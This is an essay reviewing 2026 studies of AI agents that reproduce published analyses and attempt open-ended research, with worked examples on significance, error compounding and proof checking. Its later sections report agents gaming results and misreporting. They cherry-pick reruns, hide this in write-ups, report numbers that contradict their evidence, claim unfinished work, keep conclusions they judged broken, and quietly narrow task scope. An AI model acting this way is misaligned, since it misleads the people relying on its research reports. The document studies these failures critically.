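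One agent, translating an R script on trust in parliament into Python, used the wrong data even though it had the right file. The script loads `data_clean_5pct.rds`, but the agent's translation assumed the data were already in memory as `data_clean`. When the program crashed, the agent fixed it by loading `data_clean.rds`. A file with that name happened to exist, so the program ran and the agent reached the wrong conclusion about the claim. The agent had read the correct name earlier, so it may have forgotten the name rather than misunderstood the study. Another crash would have been less harmful because it would have shown that something was wrong.

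The benchmark counts execution errors by searching the logs for error messages, so its count misses cases like this. GPT-5 crashed far less often than GPT-4o, with 38 errors on the 19 studies compared with 193, but these counts are a poor measure of how often either model analyzed the wrong thing.

### Misreading the outcome of a replication

Agents that ran the analysis well still often gave the wrong verdict. The o3 agent scored 95.2 for execution but was wrong about 13 of the 39 claims, and GPT-5 was wrong about 9. Always answering that the criteria were met would be right for 51 percent of the claims, slightly more than GPT-5-mini got right. An agent that reached no conclusion also counted as wrong, so not all of these failures were misreadings.

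An agent might misread a correct result. For example, suppose the original coefficient is 0.30 and the new one is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06. An agent might report a successful replication because the two coefficients have the same sign. But 0.10 / 0.06 is 1.67, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level, so the new result does not meet the criterion for replication.

This would not prove the original claim false. If the true effect were 0.10, a study with this standard error would find a significant positive effect only about 38 percent of the time. An agent that concluded "there is no effect" would make a different conceptual error by treating a lack of significance as evidence that the effect is zero.

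Translating code into Python is another source of wrong verdicts, according to *ReplicatorBench*, because details such as which data file to use can get lost. But translation seems to have helped overall. The F1 score for verdicts rose from 74.5 to 84.2 for GPT-5, from 55.6 to 62.4 for o3 and from 45.5 to 59.8 for GPT-4o, probably because more programs ran. When GPT-5 had no code and had to write its own from the description, its verdicts agreed less often with those of the human teams.

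The interpretation scores are less reliable than the verdicts because they depend on an LLM judge. The table uses GPT-4o as the judge. With GPT-5 as the judge, o3's score falls from 94.5 to 72.1 and GPT-4o's from 82.3 to 53.4. The AI verdicts are compared with fixed human verdicts, but on only 39 claims, so the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy is wide, from about 62 to 87 percent.

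### How many failed reproductions point to an unsound paper?

If an agent fails to reproduce a paper, the fault may lie with the agent or with the paper. The following calculation is illustrative, and its rates are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose 90 percent of papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 80 percent of the sound ones and wrongly passes 10 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 papers:

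| | Agent reproduces it | Agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound papers | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Unsound papers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 failures, or one third, come from unsound papers. In symbols,

P(unsound | failure) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

A success is much more informative, since only 10 of the 730 papers that pass, or 1.4 percent, are unsound. PaperRepro's alarms were correct 35 percent of the time, close to the one third in this example, although its error rates and mix of papers were different.

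The share of the agent's failures that occur on unsound papers depends heavily on both the agent and the papers. If the agent reproduced 95 percent of the sound papers, it would fail on only 45 of them, and two thirds of its failures would be on unsound papers. If 25 percent of the papers were unsound and the agent were no better than before, that share would be 60 percent. Hu and colleagues cite a large reproduction project that found coding errors in 25 percent of papers, but many coding errors don't change the findings, so the percentage of unsound papers is probably lower.

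Running a second agent would help if the two made independent mistakes. Both would then fail to reproduce 36 sound papers and 81 unsound ones, so 69 percent of the papers that both failed to reproduce would be unsound. If both agents misread a paper in the same way, the second run would add nothing.

Even the original agent could save work as a first filter. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 for people to reproduce one study in a leading economics journal. At that price, checking all 1,000 papers would cost $365,000. Checking only the 270 failures would cost about $99,000 and would find 90 of the 100 unsound papers if the human checkers made no mistakes.

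## Beyond reproduction: do the same errors limit automated research?

An agent that misreads a published experiment might make similar mistakes in its own research, but reproduction is an imperfect test of this. It is harder than original research in one way, because the agent has to match the authors' choices, so a reasonable alternative can count as an error. It is also easier, because the authors have already found a question worth asking and a method that works. Several studies from 2026 therefore gave agents research problems without showing them an answer.

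### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the expected data.

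Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits, its own virtual machine and full access to the web. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions and written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper got a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

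The agents could handle the programming, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing GPU machines, and their first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches. They went wrong when they tested those ideas. On the question about tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

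The agent had made a conceptual error about what its results showed. A small test can lead to this mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new method raises accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 100 examples each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 6.3 percentage points, so the agent would find a significant improvement only about 12 percent of the time. It would need about 1,250 examples for each method to find one 80 percent of the time. An agent that drops the idea because the small test showed no significant improvement has learned almost nothing about whether the idea works.

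Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure:

- **Poor judgment about what is publishable.** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- **Uncreative responses to flaws.** When AI reviewers criticized a draft, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment.
- **Too little backtracking.** They reran individual experiments but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
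- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both runs used less than half of the $3,000. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.
- **Instruction drift.** The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length early on, then ignored them.

Only poor judgment clearly involves misunderstanding evidence. The others are closer to giving up early, which was also common in reproduction.

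To check whether OpenClaw was responsible, the researchers repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent improved on the earlier work by using real data with a genuine shift. However, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving little to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But bias is unlikely to explain such low grades, because the agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft either and raised many of the same objections.

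### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that relies on a measured score instead of reviewers' opinions. The agents had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recently published method. Language models often learn to program from a single score for each attempt. SDPO also learns from text feedback, such as error messages, which can show why an attempt failed (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026).

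GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the changes the task allowed, it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so this result may understate what the underlying model could do.

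Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good ones. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, so the method will seem to work. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores, so this was not a conceptual error. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

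Newer models did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, probably from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also seemed to know the method, but gave up on it after several negative experiments and claimed as its main contribution a different change that added little. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper. That task is close to reimplementation, so a lack of new ideas cannot be the only problem.

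The test covers only one innovation. Training models to reproduce papers may also help with the practical side. *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) describes Faraday, a small model trained to direct OpenAI's Codex. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of machine-learning tasks like those in its training and on 60 percent of tasks from a field it had not trained on.

### Follow-ups to national-laboratory papers

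*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents outside AI research. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each scientist specified what a successful paper would have to establish.

Agents got these requirements along with the original paper, code and data. They could use the internet and had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times. GPT-6 Astra then judged whether each submission was honest, was complete and met the scientist's standard.

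None of the 135 submissions met every requirement, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not finished. These groups overlap. A mismatch between paper and code could come from a misunderstanding, a forgotten change or deliberate fabrication, so failing the check does not prove that an agent lied. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

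| Agent | Honesty items passed (%) | Scientist's items passed (%) | Submissions passing every honesty item (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 51.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 0 |
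| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 |

As in PRBench, the percentages of items passed are more informative than the overall success rate of zero, because a single missing item fails a submission. Some requirements are administrative. Missing or inadequate files and records, such as a timestamped plan, counted against 128 submissions, while 83 missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra's lead is a little uncertain because it graded its own work, but Claude Opus 5.5 also did far better than Opus 5, so honesty seems to be improving quickly.

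Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs to find out what went wrong. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

The largest collection of such runs is AutoResearchEval, which Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published work from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks and withheld the findings. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, producing 800 traces. Experts read a sample and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs then looked for these patterns in all 800 traces.

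The judge found 12,712 failures, or about 16 per run. Only 7.9 percent were engineering problems such as crashes. In 72.1 percent of runs, the report described a method that differed from the code. In 69 percent, the agent took a shortcut such as validating its method with a test that could not fail.

Most often, in 82.5 percent of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then kept its conclusion. One agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the network had an *R*² of 0.076, meaning its squared error was only 7.6 percent lower than that of always predicting the average. The agent wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and the main finding "uninterpretable", but then opened its abstract with the 22.4 percent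 figure.

If that figure refers to root-mean-square error, the simple model's own *R*² was only about 0.44:

1 − (1 − 0.224)² × (1 − 0.076) ≈ 0.44.

The agent had noted that models usually score above 0.6 on this kind of task, so the simple model may not have been good either. MiniMax-M2.7 made a similar mistake while reproducing a paper. It noted that its baseline was far too weak but continued anyway.

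Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning that they do not reliably check their results against the evidence, revise them when necessary, and question whether their approach was sound. The heating and cooling example supports only part of this claim. The agent correctly questioned its result, but nothing in the system made it act on that doubt.

Fei and colleagues' design does not support their conclusion that the problem comes from the models rather than the scaffolds. They drew it because all eight combinations of model and scaffold showed the same patterns, but no model ran in two scaffolds. Six models ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI. All eight agents also reviewed their own reports without any outside check, which could produce the same failures whatever the model. The researchers suggest that a system could block a report until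 the agent fixes a flaw it has found, but they did not test this.

The individual percentages are also uncertain. The judge agreed fairly well with experts on 50 runs (κ = 0.75), but the researchers did not report its agreement for each pattern, and they have less confidence in the patterns that involve self-review.

### Do errors multiply over a long project?

A common argument against automated research is that small errors add up. If a project has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time, the chance that it gets all of them right is

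0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The runs in AutoResearchEval averaged 92 steps, which would lower the chance of finishing without error to about 16 percent. An agent would need 99.8 percent accuracy at each step to complete 50 steps without error nine times out of ten.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If each step had a 98 percent chance of success, a project of 1,000 steps would succeed about twice in a billion attempts. Yet Qwen3.8-Max's five-day reproduction succeeded, almost certainly because the model fixed mistakes along the way.

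A slightly better model includes checks. If the agent makes an error at a rate *e* per step, catches a share *c* of its errors and fixes a share *r* of those it catches, the chance that all *n* steps end up right is

[1 − *e*(1 − *cr*)]ⁿ.

The table applies this formula and two variations to 50 steps. In every row, the agent makes an error on an average of 2 percent of steps, before any corrections. The other rates are illustrative.

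| Assumption | Chance that all 50 steps end up right (%) |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and the agent fixes none | 36 |
| All errors fall in one run out of ten | 90 |
| The agent catches 90 percent of errors and fixes them all | 90 |
| The agent catches 90 percent but fixes only half of those | 58 |
| The agent catches and fixes 90 percent of slips but no conceptual errors, which make up a quarter of all errors | 72 |

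The second row describes an agent that makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and gets a fifth of the steps wrong in the tenth. Errors tend to cluster like this because one mistake can cause many others. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four research attempts with models from 2025, and three of the attempts failed. In one, a single error in a baseline led the agent to simplify the method repeatedly instead of looking for the fault. Treating each later mistake as independent would exaggerate how often such projects fail.

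In practice, good checks also keep errors from carrying into later work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper doing part of the main agent's work, made up or misreported results. The main agent had been told to double-check such work, and it caught all five.

But a check is of little use if it relies on the same mistake it should catch. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Fable 5 planned to test four versions of its method at two settings, but its script scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment on the script's list had finished, instead of every experiment in the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four of the planned ones had never run.

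After the checks, slips occur on 0.15 percent of steps and conceptual errors on 0.5 percent (last row of the table), so the share of errors that are conceptual rises from a quarter to about three quarters. Better testing and debugging can therefore make an agent much more reliable and still leave it with mostly conceptual errors.

### Research with a score or a proof checker

Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used eight unpublished AI research tasks to test how well models design experiments and interpret results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill mattered less. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less compute (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

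This is strong evidence that poor experimental judgment is not a fixed weakness of language models. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that Kirgis and colleagues tested. However, the researchers had already chosen each problem and a way to score the solution. An agent that misinterprets an experiment in this setting will usually see its next attempt score badly.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work for days on training a small language model in fewer steps, a task that also has a clear score. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method. Newer models still have trouble with less clearly defined work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including these two, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organization.

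The strongest evidence for automated research comes from mathematics. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Q* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation group METR, quotes an account of Anthropic's result in which the employee who prompted Claude was not a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to the model. The note adds that simple prompts can hide human expertise in choosing problems, training models and verifying solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

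Errors need not compound in mathematics, even in a long proof, because a mathematician or an agent can write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would fail at most 50-step projects if nothing checked its work. If a checker rejects every wrong step, the agent needs about 51 attempts on average to complete all 50 steps (50 / 0.98), one more than if it made no errors.

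Even a proof checker can't catch every conceptual error, because the formal statement it checks may not be the theorem the user meant to prove. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative for natural numbers, although this is false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone still has to check what the formal statement means, which for a famous conjecture usually involves reading a short statement that many mathematicians understand.

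### Why an empirical claim has no proof checker

The meaning of an empirical claim depends on many decisions about samples, measurements and comparisons. A program can confirm that an agent calculated an average correctly, but not that the average was the right quantity to calculate. The agent that treated the string tension as a quark-mass parameter could have written a valid program, because no rule of logic connects a symbol in its code to the physical quantity it is meant to represent.

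*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) compares data analysis with software. A programmer can test each version of a program and reject the ones that fail. An analyst who tries different models on the same data gets more possible explanations, but often no new evidence about which one is right. Getting that evidence requires an experiment in which the explanations predict different results.

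As a demonstration, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey data and asked them to reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression. Both agents had to make choices a specialist could defend. One found that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The other found no significant association.

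The results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its result per 1 nmol/L. Per 10 nmol/L, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. The effect is also tiny on a 0-to-27 scale. Still, a reader who saw only one report would have reached the conclusion requested in that agent's prompt.

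### Trying to break the result

Fa and Culjak propose that researchers who use agents should have to show that they tried to disprove their own claims. The agent would look for other explanations, such as a biased sample or a faulty measurement, and run tests that the claim should fail if one of them were true. Journals would require a complete analysis that reviewers' agents could also try to find flaws in. Such checks used to take too much time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can also try to refute it.

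The POPPER system already does part of this. It designs a series of tests of a hypothesis and converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. E-values from successive tests can be multiplied, so the agent can stop after any of them. For example, e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12 have a product of 24. If there were no effect, the product would reach 20 at most 5 percent of the time. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training, in much less time.

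The 5 percent limit holds only if each test is relevant to the hypothesis. In one of POPPER's false positives, an agent found a significant link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of blood cell, and wrongly took this as support for its hypothesis. An agent can get the statistics right and still misunderstand what they are evidence for. POPPER also works only with existing databases, so it can't run a new experiment that might reveal such a mistake.

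The proposal is also weaker if the same agent is both researcher and critic. Agents in the studies by Kirgis, Fei and their colleagues often received or wrote good criticism and then kept their conclusions. They could do the same with a required section on attempted refutations, recording a fatal flaw there without fixing it. The critic needs the power to block the paper and should preferably be a person or a model that did not help design the study.

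Such a critic would also have to approve good work. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their AI reviewers recognized bad papers or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad. If an agent runs enough tests, even a true claim will eventually fail one. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which failures would count against the claim.

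The newest models show some ability to design such tests themselves. In a later issue of his newsletter, Clark describes a task in which an agent must measure how a material conducts heat. The agent gets a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and can design four more. The simulator may leave out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, and the agent isn't told. When the simulator left out physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

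Unlike the agents analyzing the vitamin D data, these agents could check their assumptions against new measurements. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to make this possible for much more of science. But an agent that chose the wrong quantity to measure could still get very accurate data about it, because the laboratory would measure whatever the agent requested.
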